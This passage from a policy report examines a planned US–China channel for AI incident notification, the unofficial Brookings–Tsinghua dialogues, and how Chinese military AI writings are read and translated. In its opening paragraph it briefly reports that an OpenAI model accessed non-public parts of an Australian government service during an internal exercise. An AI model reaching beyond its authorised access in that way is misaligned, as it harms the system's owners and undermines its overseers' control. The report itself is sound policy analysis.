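Washington and Beijing have not defined what kind of event requires a message. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "serious incidents" without saying what makes one serious, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise. The incident involved an American company and a third country, and the September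 texts do not make clear whether Washington should tell Beijing about something like it.

According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree about who should set the threshold. China wants a reciprocal definition and fears that the United States will set it alone. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow shows that governments can write a usable trigger for notification. It required each side to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But a possible nuclear explosion is much easier to recognize than a serious AI incident.

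It is also unknown who would operate the line. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury does not run a military watch center, and Huxiu notes that China has not publicly assigned anyone to its end. Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI risk, including the PLA, two security ministries and the internet regulator, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. If the channel stays with the trade negotiators, a warning about a drone might have to pass from the American navy to the Pentagon, the White House and the Treasury, then to a Chinese vice premier's office, and finally to the Central Military Commission.

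There is also no published response time. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on Bessent's New York speech of November 10, describes a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and EconoTimes reports that Bessent expects notification to be swift. Neither report gives a number of hours or describes what the receiving side should do. EconoTimes also summarizes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

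The November dialogue was supposed to settle some of this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue in November will discuss"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that the two sides put off the specifics in September because they had too little time. According to the account, they still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would go further than a typical confidence-building measure, which has no penalties.

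The November exchange may not have taken place, at least not as a separate meeting. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. Two days later, Xinhua reported that Xi had called in general terms for more communication about AI risks, but it did not report a round of the dialogue. Bessent did not mention one either when he described the results of the Shenzhen trip in a CNBC interview reported by Reuters. On November 24, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still said the next round was set for November.

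Apparently, neither government had announced by early December that officials had met. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Either way, the channel still had no public definition of an incident, no named operators and no deadline for a reply.

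### The Godek–Elmgren proposal

The standing forum that Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose is one of the more detailed public plans for filling these gaps. They call it the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, or AIRID. It would have four functions, Godek and Elmgren write:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
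- setting up procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Defining terms first is sensible, because officials cannot write a notification procedure until they know what it covers. The American proposal and the commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, which is close to the Chinese state, both begin with definitions, even if the two governments would disagree over the wording.

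Godek and Elmgren propose that a coordinating group run the dialogue, led by a representative appointed by each government. Subgroups, including technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, would do the detailed work and cover both military and civilian AI. Industry matters because the company that built a model may be the only party able to explain why it failed. The groups and their work would be introduced in phases.

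They adapt the format of the maritime agreement, whose working groups and annual meetings bring together people who know the subject. They also borrow its modest aim, so AI specialists would not have to settle who may buy which chips, just as officers at the maritime meetings do not settle who owns a reef. The last of the four functions is the closest to what the maritime meetings already do, since they spend much of their time reviewing encounters.

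For AI failures in the physical world, such as a drone that hits a ship, Godek and Elmgren would adapt the maritime agreement, the policy talks and the telephone link instead of using the new body. The clear advantage is that the officers who use these channels already know each other and have some access to the forces involved. But China could still cancel the meetings and leave the telephone unanswered, which is the main weakness of the existing channels.

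*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, draws the opposite conclusion from that history and favors placing the channel in civilian agencies, because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military institutions. It concedes that no channel is immune, and the record supports both points. In August 2022, along with the military meetings, China suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs and crime, most of which civilian agencies handled.

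The same recommendations would leave clearly hostile incidents, meaning those that one side attributes to the other government, to different mechanisms. This would keep accusations out of a channel meant for accidents. But in the first hours, nobody may know whether an incident was hostile. A false satellite signal could come from a Chinese ship, a criminal or a faulty transmitter, and the Americans would have to choose a channel before they knew which. A safer rule would let either side send a first message about any dangerous event and decide later where to continue the discussion.

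A channel that sits idle until an emergency is also likely to fail in one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Routine exchanges, the second of AIRID's functions, would give officials a reason to use the line every month and a chance to notice when a number no longer works.

### What a caller could truthfully report within an hour

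Suppose an uncrewed boat has just come dangerously close to a foreign warship, and the officer on duty wants to explain what happened. The officer could easily answer some of the other side's questions, but the most important ones would be harder.

| Question | Could the caller answer within an hour? |
|---|---|
| Is the boat yours? | Yes |
| Where was it, and what did it do? | Partly, because the boat's own record may be wrong |
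| Did a person order the maneuver? | Usually, after speaking to the commander who controls the boat |
| Is the boat back under control? | Yes, if the radio link works |
| Could other boats with the same software do this? | Probably not with confidence |
| Did someone interfere with it? | No, except in obvious cases |
| Why did the software act as it did? | No |

Finding the cause takes longer because engineers need the boat's logs, which may have sunk with it, and then have to reproduce the failure. Conventional software usually behaves the same way when given the same inputs, but a language model may answer differently each time, so a successful test does not prove that the system worked during the incident. The investigation could easily take weeks.

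The pressure to explain sooner is dangerous. Hours after USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, American officials announced that the plane had been descending toward the ship, outside the normal air corridor. The navy's investigation later found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor. The officials had repeated what the crew believed, so they probably weren't lying, but the correction made the United States look dishonest. A caller who offers a cause an hour after an AI failure also risks making their country look dishonest if the explanation proves wrong.

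A short factual message, much as Qi proposes, would avoid it: "One of our uncrewed boats approached your frigate at 10:14. No officer ordered the approach. We have stopped all boats of that type in the area. We do not know the cause and will call again in three hours." All of this could be true within an hour, and the other side would have to take the caller's word only for the second statement.

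A government would also make that second statement after a deliberate provocation. The balloon incident is the closest precedent. On February 3, 2023, China's foreign ministry said that an uncrewed airship with little ability to steer had drifted far off course. American officials called it a surveillance balloon and treated the explanation as a cover story. Later that year Milley said that winds had probably pushed it off its path and that it had gathered no intelligence over the United States. The claim about drifting may have been true, but China made it six days after the balloon entered American airspace, along with a claim about weather research that few in Washington believed.

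The Chinese explanation would have been more believable if it had come sooner, or if the Americans had been able to see evidence for themselves. The same applies to an explanation of the uncrewed boat's behavior. If the other boats stop and the destroyer turns away, the frigate's captain has evidence that does not depend on trust. An American commander might hesitate to give such orders, because they would take useful craft out of service and reveal that all of them may share a fault. Admitting that a false signal can fool the boat would reveal even more, so the caller might leave that out while saying nothing false.

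China's need for political clearance makes a reply within the hour unlikely, but the first message does not require a reply. A Chinese duty officer could accept a written notice and pass it upward without saying anything on China's behalf. This favors sending text, as the Washington–Moscow line did, in a form that both militaries have agreed on and translated beforehand. A phone call can follow once Chinese leaders have decided what to say. Notifying the United States of a Chinese accident is harder, since a Chinese officer whose own drone has failed may need permission even to send the notice. Xi could give that permission in advance for a narrow list of accidents, and scholars and retired officers could test the notice's wording in an unofficial crisis exercise before either military adopted it.

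## Unofficial dialogues and what they have produced

American and Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers already work through hypothetical AI accidents together. The best-documented meetings are between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two have been meeting since October 2019, and started more than four years before their governments first discussed AI in Geneva.

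The idea came up in July 2019 at a conference in Beijing. Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired the center. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, was worried about an arms race. People in both capitals were talking about one, but the two sides had little contact, so each might arm itself because it misunderstood what the other was doing. He also expected two countries to agree on rules more easily than many could, and hoped that others would adopt them later.

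The dialogue had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). CISS (2026) reported that more than 40 people attended the 14th round, in Munich in February 2026. They discussed loss of control over AI, its misuse by non-state actors, and its effects on nuclear and biological security, so military AI is now only part of the agenda.

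### How an unofficial dialogue works

Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy until 2023, leads the American team. Its other members include former White House officials and academics such as Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The best-known Chinese members teach at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Xiao says CISS also draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who hold their own meetings between rounds.

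Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, made a fortune selling iron ore, mostly to China, so he has a business interest in calm relations, though there is no sign that this has affected the talks. Because the funding is private, neither government can end the dialogue by cutting a budget, but Beijing could end it in other ways, since Tsinghua is a state university.

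The teams meet in neutral countries, where neither needs a visa from the other's government or has to talk within reach of its police. Munich is also convenient because many participants go there every February for the security conference. Other dialogues meet in China or the United States. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American nonprofit, published the results of one held in Beijing on the digital economy, which ended with joint recommendations to both governments.

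The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks that this reduced the pressure on participants, because they didn't have to perform for an audience, and that dinners and private conversations built as much trust as the formal sessions. When the pandemic forced the teams to meet online, they already knew each other.

What participants learn reaches American officials mostly through personal contacts. A former senior American official who takes part in a different dialogue told DefenseScoop that participants can debrief old colleagues "over a beer". On the Chinese side, CISS has a regular way to pass on ideas because it does research for government ministries. It names the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. A proposal about weapons would still have to get from these ministries to the PLA.

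### Two glossaries

The teams soon found they were using the same words for different things. Each team wrote its own glossary, drawing on its government's publications where it could, so that readers could compare the two. The teams did not try to agree on common definitions. The first parts, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), came out in August 2024. At the 12th round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms related to risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

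| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | Either "unacceptable", with at least the five traits in China's 2022 paper, or "acceptable", if people can intervene at any time |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have trained on | A person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike |
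| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not do what people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The entries on autonomous weapons repeat each government's position, though the Chinese one adds that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defenses.

Surprisingly, the Chinese entry on human control is stricter than the American one in one respect. A commander who sends 100 drones to attack landing ships could meet the American definition by making a well-informed decision before launch. The Chinese definition requires a person to confirm each strike, which is impossible once the enemy has jammed the radio link. But the Chinese entry says that meaningful human control is "not an official military term" and presents the definition as the scholars' own understanding. The American entry comes from a primer by two American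 scholars and isn't official either, so PLA officers and American commanders could disregard both definitions.

The difference over what counts as loss of control could matter for the new channel for AI incidents. The Chinese definition appears in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. By that definition, the American patrol boat in the South China Sea was out of control as soon as it turned toward the Chinese frigate, because nobody had intended the turn. An American could reply that the destroyer's crew could still steer the boat and so had not lost control of it. If the channel covered "loss of control", China might expect a message that the United States saw no reason to send.

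Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and also organizes or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. By analogy, the American navy would have had overall control of the boat but not effective control of the turn. A government could then admit that a boat was its own without admitting that it had ordered what the boat did.

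Some of the definitions would be hard to use. In the American glossary, a catastrophic risk is one that could permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For the United States, 20% is nearly 70 million people, so a nuclear attack that destroyed one large city would probably not count.

### Rehearsing accidents

Schneider began with short hypothetical cases. One case in the first set was about AI and nuclear weapons, and Schneider found that the teams could discuss it. Later the teams played games in which Americans and Chinese sat on the same side and tried to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI system made a mistake. Schneider wrote the cases so that the players could not tell which country had caused the accident. The two teams also took turns choosing the subjects, which showed each team what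 the other feared most.

Hiding which country's weapon misfired makes the discussion easier, but it removes much of what makes a real accident dangerous. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, experts' advice after a misfire depended on whether they thought China wanted to escalate. A player who doesn't know the country cannot make that judgment. These games are therefore better for working out what a government should say after an accident than for predicting whether its rival would believe it.

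The teams also exchanged memos on how AI fails, which Meserole considers among the most useful things they did. If each side thinks the other does not understand the technology's faults, it will expect the other to rush unsafe systems into service and will be tempted to do the same. The memos showed each team that the other knew about the faults, but this only helps if the people who decide what to deploy also know that the other side understands them.

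In more recent rounds, including the one in Dubai in November 2025, the teams have used cases to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's report on the 13th round (2025).

### Preventing a crisis or limiting the harm

The dialogue's most detailed work on military AI is the joint paper from late 2025 to which Xiao contributed. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the main part, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao replied to it. Sisson distinguishes governance, which makes an AI-powered military crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. A rule that keeps uncrewed boats away from foreign warships would be governance, and a hotline for use after a collision would be preparedness.

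Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. The first is a technical failure or something a government does, on purpose or by accident. The second is the resulting action, such as a drone firing, which the other side sees without seeing its cause. The third is the action's effects, such as deaths or damage. In the fourth, the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems that could also fail.

Governments cannot deal with every possible failure at once, so Sisson suggests three ways to rank them: by probability and seriousness, by the number of scenarios in which each could cause a crisis, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. Nobody has enough data to estimate the probabilities. Sun considers ranking by readiness the most practical method but warns that it could miss a technology that matures suddenly. Sun would therefore start with systems close to deployment and keep watching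 the rest.

Kahl turns the framework into a list of measures. Some are meant to prevent a crisis:

- each side would notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems
- neither would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control
- in routine encounters, such as when a ship shadows another, a person would have to authorize any use of weapons

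Other measures would limit the harm, such as standard procedures for communicating when an AI system does something unintended. Kahl also wants both sides to promise not to use AI to impersonate each other's officials, and to agree on ways to verify a voice or a text. Without such checks, a third party could fake a call from a Chinese general during a crisis.

The rule about authorizing weapons is the most ambitious of these, but it would have helped only partly in the South China Sea. It would have stopped the American destroyer's software from returning fire by itself, but the frigate's human captain could still have sunk the boat. The rule would also need an exception for automatic missile defenses. Kahl accepts that limits on military AI would be hard to verify, and proposes exchanging testing methods but not code.

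Sun is skeptical about relying on a human's presence, because in many systems the person does little more than give formal approval. Sun wants militaries to keep detailed logs of AI errors and to build technical checks into crisis channels, so that officials can tell a failure from an attack. Xiao puts more weight on politics and argues that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. If Xiao is right, most of Kahl's list will have to wait, but several of its measures are meant to help build that trust.

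### The Thailand meeting and other exchanges

A separate group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week officials from the two governments met in Geneva. Its work was closer to what a military does day to day. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the organizer, but the Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

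When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the group was writing definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Americans took some time to realize that their Chinese counterparts meant something different by the term. Later the group turned to testing, and the Americans went to Thailand intending to finalize a set of standards. They met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

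In one of the group's exercises, a weapon from one fictional country kills a pilot from another, and the first country has to show that an algorithm was at fault. The participants quickly concluded that nobody would believe the explanation. According to the former senior official, this persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were not enough. A country that wants others to believe an incident was an accident has to be able to show how carefully it tested the weapon beforehand.

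The same problem comes up after an accident. Neither government would let the other investigate its forces, so the group worked on standards for how each should investigate itself. The standards were meant to assure the other country that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. That assurance would be a useful second message after a first notice saying only that the cause is unknown.

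The discussions were not always friendly. The former official recalled that a Chinese official once proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the result would be one dead American. The former official thought it might have been a joke.

Retired generals and admirals from both countries have also met since 2008 in the Sanya Initiative, which is named after the Chinese resort where it began and covers relations between the two militaries as a whole. CISS has run a similar dialogue on AI with European experts, which met four times in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

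### Did the talks shape official policy?

Participants say the unofficial dialogues influenced policy. Kahl said the teams had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and was proud that Biden and Xi later endorsed the principle in Lima. Forrest went further and said the progress came from publishing a common glossary. Qi writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

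The timing and wording of the Lima statement are consistent with the dialogue having influenced it. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings reported that the teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Lima statement, that understanding covers only the decision, whereas the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covered everything critical to informing and carrying it out. The two presidents therefore adopted wording closer to the experts' than to the existing American policy.

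Others had also proposed that formula. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from China and Russia. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make such a commitment. American officials had their own reasons to want the Lima statement and did not need to get the idea from the dialogue.

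The idea may even have passed from the US government to the dialogue. Kahl's office at the Pentagon was responsible for the 2022 review, and he became head of the American team after leaving government. Brookings does not say when the teams reached their understanding, so it is unclear whether the understanding came before or after the American policy. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, by giving Chinese scholars time to explain the idea to officials who had not yet accepted it, but there is no public evidence of this.

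Forrest's claim about the glossary is weaker. The teams published two separate glossaries only 11 weeks before Lima, and the American one has no entry on nuclear decisions. The evidence that the dialogue influenced the Lima statement is the timing, the similar wording, and accounts from participants and a funder. None of these people cites an official who used the dialogue's work in negotiating the statement.

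An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without unofficial dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the Woodside summit of November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI. The participant said officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The claim is plausible, but AI was hard to overlook that autumn. Two weeks before Woodside, both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain, and in October Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had published an essay urging the two presidents to discuss the subject.

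The official talks in Geneva are a better test, because the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was partly intended to prepare for them. By then it had held at least nine rounds, and Brookings had published a list of topics for the governments to discuss, including unintended escalation and attacks on critical infrastructure. Ryan Hass, a member of the American team, nevertheless called the Geneva talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). After five years of talks between experts, the two governments still arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve.

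From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts met regularly to discuss nuclear strategy, and a Pentagon agency paid for much of the series. The organizers hoped the meetings would lead to official nuclear talks, but no lasting official dialogue followed, and the agency stopped paying. Unofficial talks may help governments word an agreement they already want, but they have been much less successful at making governments want one.

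### Who is missing from the room

Many officials doubt that people outside government can achieve much. Hass has heard this in and out of office, and raised it with David Edelman of MIT, another member of the American team. Edelman replied that being outside government is partly an advantage. Participants can try out an idea, and both governments can deny any connection with it if it fails. Officials also lack the time for what Edelman called "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies".

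This is a good defense of the research, but it does not show that anyone in power reads it. A team that reports to old colleagues depends on those colleagues still being in government, and several of the best-known Americans in the Brookings group served under Obama or Biden. Unofficial talks cannot show that China's leaders approve of them. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told an audience in October 2026 that official talks matter because they show approval "from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

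Another criticism is that the same people come each time, though the participants regard this as a strength. Kahl praised the "consistent teams", and Meserole credits personal relationships for the candid discussions. New people do join, such as Dong Ting of CISS, who entered through the terminology group in 2023. But the trust is between the individuals who take part. Xiao claims only that the dialogue built trust "among our experts", and this doesn't directly help a frigate captain who has never met them.

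Critics also say that Chinese participants have to follow the official line. The public discussion in January 2025 showed some sign of this. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, nobody answered at first. Then Schneider described American policy, and none of the Chinese panelists added anything. They spoke much more freely about whether AI will match human abilities in general. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University doubted that current methods would achieve this, and Xiao said that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about it.

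A public webinar is the hardest place to depart from an official position. Schneider answers this criticism by pointing to the fictional cases, which she says get people away from their scripts. The remark about one dead American was clearly unscripted. Hearing an official position can also be useful if the other side has misunderstood it, as the Americans in Shanahan's group had. But if a Chinese scholar says something new in private, the Americans cannot easily tell whether it reflects PLA thinking or only the scholar's own opinion.

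The most serious weakness is the lack of serving PLA officers. CISS usually publishes how many people attend but names few of them, so outsiders cannot count the officers. However, Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. Serving Chinese officers attended the earlier nuclear talks in a personal capacity, so their absence is not inevitable. Xiao replies that scholars should do the research in advance when governments are not ready to talk. Qi wants the results to reach "concrete military-security decision-making" and describes this as the next step, which suggests it has not happened yet.

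American officers are scarce too, but the Chinese team can read Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's other published rules. Schneider said in 2025 that the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. Until the PLA sends officers or publishes its rules, Americans who want to know how it thinks about AI have to rely mainly on what its officers and researchers write for each other in Chinese.

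## Chinese military AI documents and who reads them

Chinese officers and engineers publish a great deal about military AI, including textbooks, newspaper columns, articles on drone navigation and procurement notices. These texts differ widely in authority. A newspaper column may give only its author's opinion, while a procurement notice shows that some unit was willing to spend money on an idea.

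### What each kind of text can show

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| State plans and UN position papers | The State Council and the foreign ministry | What the leadership wants built, and what it lets diplomats say |
| PLA textbooks | Strategists at the PLA's academies | What officers learn about war |
| PLA newspapers | Officers and military scholars, under party editors | Which ideas the leadership wants soldiers to discuss |
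| Technical journals | Military and civilian researchers | Which problems researchers are trying to solve |
| Procurement notices | Units that want to buy something | What a unit wanted on a particular date |

The State Council's 2017 plan for AI is mostly about the civilian economy, but it also calls for AI that supports military command and equipment. The European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), an annotated bibliography, recommends reading civilian plans alongside military ones because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between the two sectors. Since the State Council does not command the PLA, its plans are better evidence of where money will go than of how units will use weapons.

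The standard text on military strategy is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which serving officers write and other officers study. The PLA's two leading institutes, the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University, have produced six editions in four decades. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, considers the academy's 2013 edition the most authoritative because of its detail and its authors. The university's 2020 edition adds sections on technology but mostly repeats earlier thinking. The main text on how the PLA would fight a blockade or a landing is the *Science of Campaigns*, from 2006, which does not cover AI.

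Both books also predate much of the PLA's current organization or say little about it. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations that would probably be more useful than either book, but the PLA has not released the full text. At a recent unofficial dialogue, PLA participants suggested to Morris that no new edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* was coming.

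*PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, is much more current. According to *PLA Daily translation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the newspaper's readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police, and its editors check that articles fit military and party positions. The newspaper's column on intelligentized warfare had passed 70 installments by April 2023. An argument published there is acceptable to the editors, but commanders may never have adopted it.

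### Who puts the texts into English

Several American organizations publish translations of Chinese documents. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university, published an English version of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* in 2022. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates policy documents and technical writing on AI. Interpret: China, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, translates speeches and essays by Chinese officials and scholars. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates articles for the newsletter ChinAI, though most concern companies and research rather than weapons.

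DigiChina focuses on technology policy but also explains summit language, such as "constructive strategic stability" (建设性战略稳定), the concept the two governments adopted for their relationship in May 2026. Volunteers also translate documents. A post on LessWrong, for example, translates a January 2025 *PLA Daily* article about how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, might change war.

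Nobody seems to have measured what share of Chinese writing on military AI is available in English. The largest gaps are probably in technical journals and procurement notices, which researchers translate for their own studies and seldom publish in full. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND translated the titles of their Chinese sources themselves for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul used machine translations of more than 9,000 procurement notices for *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). They do not cite individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so a scholar who wants to check a quotation has to ask them for the source.

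### How access has shrunk

From 1974, scholars, journalists and other members of the public could subscribe to daily translations of foreign news from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a branch of the CIA. The CIA ended public access to its translations at the end of 2013. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*, a spokesman said that the system for supplying the public was outdated and too expensive to modernize, and that people could now find machine translation on the internet.

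Government analysts kept access to the translation service, but everyone else lost it. This affects officials too, because they depend on outside scholars to notice mistakes, and those scholars can no longer read the translations.

China has also restricted foreign access. Its most important archive, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), is a commercial database with an estimated 95% of academic literature in Chinese, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. In March 2023 China's internet regulator imposed new requirements on CNKI. From April 1, foreign subscribers could no longer download dissertations, conference papers, patents or statistics, according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), in which librarians protested to the company. CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China. The China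 Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that Georgetown, where CSET is based, was among those that lost access to material.

Much of this has since been restored. By April 2024 foreign users could again download theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, according to *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, a notice from East View, CNKI's American distributor. The California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) confirms that the yearbooks are available again. But in one of East View's databases, readers could still see only the abstracts of dissertations in seven of CNKI's ten subject series. Those seven included the series on politics, military affairs and law, and the one on electronics and information technology, where most theses on military AI would belong.

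Theses are useful because students describe work that their institutions do not advertise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* relies partly on a 2022 master's thesis, written at a PLA university, that translates part of a Vietnamese book on military culture. Jamestown calls the thesis "direct evidence" of planning for information operations against Vietnam. That seems too strong for a student's translation, but the thesis shows that a PLA university considered the subject suitable for a master's degree.

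Outside readers' loss of access to specifically military sources has been more lasting. Morris reports that the PLA has withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers from them, and that *China Military Science*, one of its two most authoritative journals, also appears to be unavailable now. In February 2025 China's internet regulator banned posting undisclosed information about weapons tests, exercises and the organization of units. Morris thinks the rules have already made Chinese military writers and websites more cautious, though it is too early to measure the effect.

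### One sentence, word by word

Even a short official sentence can be hard to translate. China's December 2021 position paper on military AI includes the clause 各国应不断提升人工智能技术的安全性、可靠性和可控性. A reasonable English version is "Countries should keep improving the safety, reliability and controllability of AI technology."

| Chinese | English | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 各国应 | Countries should | 应 expresses advice, not a promise |
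| 不断提升 | keep improving | No level counts as good enough |
| 人工智能技术的 | AI technology's | Civilian AI is included |
| 安全性 | safety, or security | Chinese uses one word for both |
| 可靠性 | reliability | Close to the English |
| 和可控性 | and controllability | Who has control, and how, is left open |

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies. English speakers have to choose between the two. An engineer who had to improve the safety of the American patrol boat in the South China Sea might make it stop whenever its instruments disagreed, while one who had to improve its security would try to block false satellite signals. If the two governments agreed to exchange methods for 安全 testing, one could send safety specialists and the other security specialists.

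Translators render 安全 as "safety" or "security" depending on context. In their list of sources, Wang and colleagues sensibly use "safety" in the title of the Chinese internet regulator's framework for governing AI and "security" in the title of an article about AI for monitoring the sea. In the position paper, "safety" fits better beside "reliability", but someone who reads only the English would not know that the Chinese word also covers hacking and sabotage.

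可控 (kěkòng) means "able to be controlled", which fits China's definition of an acceptable autonomous weapon as one that people can always stop. In Chinese technology policy, the word also appears in 自主可控, which describes technology that China can make and maintain without foreign suppliers. In late 2014 Chinese regulators told banks to use more "secure and controllable" (安全可控) technology, and foreign companies feared that this meant Chinese technology. A PLA buyer who asks for a "controllable" AI system may therefore want one that people can stop, one built with Chinese technology, or both.

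The third difficult term, 智能化 (zhìnénghuà), appears throughout the PLA's own writing, though not in the diplomats' sentence. 智能 means "intelligence", as in the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", and 化 works like the English ending "-ize". In 2020 Xi described the PLA's modernization as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" (机械化、信息化、智能化). Wang and colleagues explain these as a sequence in which the PLA first acquires modern weapons, then connects them and collects their data, and finally uses AI to manage the data and automate some of the weapons.

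Translators may render 智能化 as "autonomous" or "AI-enabled" because the literal "intelligentized" is awkward in English, but the Chinese term is broader than "autonomous" and vaguer than "AI-enabled." Before the September 2025 parade in Beijing, a *People's Daily* headline praised the high level of 智能化 in the equipment on show. The article's examples included uncrewed weapons, but also computer simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for keeping track of equipment. An American who read "highly autonomous" in the headline would imagine a much more dangerous force than the article described.

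Both governments published their September 2026 announcements of the AI dialogue in English, which should have made them easier to compare. In the texts that ChinaTechNews quotes, Washington wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI". The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text says they agreed on its establishment. The difference in verbs is probably only drafting, since both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange.

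The difference in names is more likely to cause trouble once officials translate the American text into Chinese. The literal Chinese for "super intelligence", 超级智能, is also what researchers call a hypothetical superhuman machine, as in English. A duty officer who read that the channel was for "超级智能 incidents" could conclude that it did not cover a lost patrol boat. A line in the channel's procedures stating that the two governments' terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

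### A misreading and its correction

A mistranslated word has already misled American intelligence. In March 2005 the US Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center published a report on threats to American satellites. According to a Chinese source quoted in the report, China would follow foreign progress in the military use of space "while actively developing ASAT systems" (weapons that destroy satellites).

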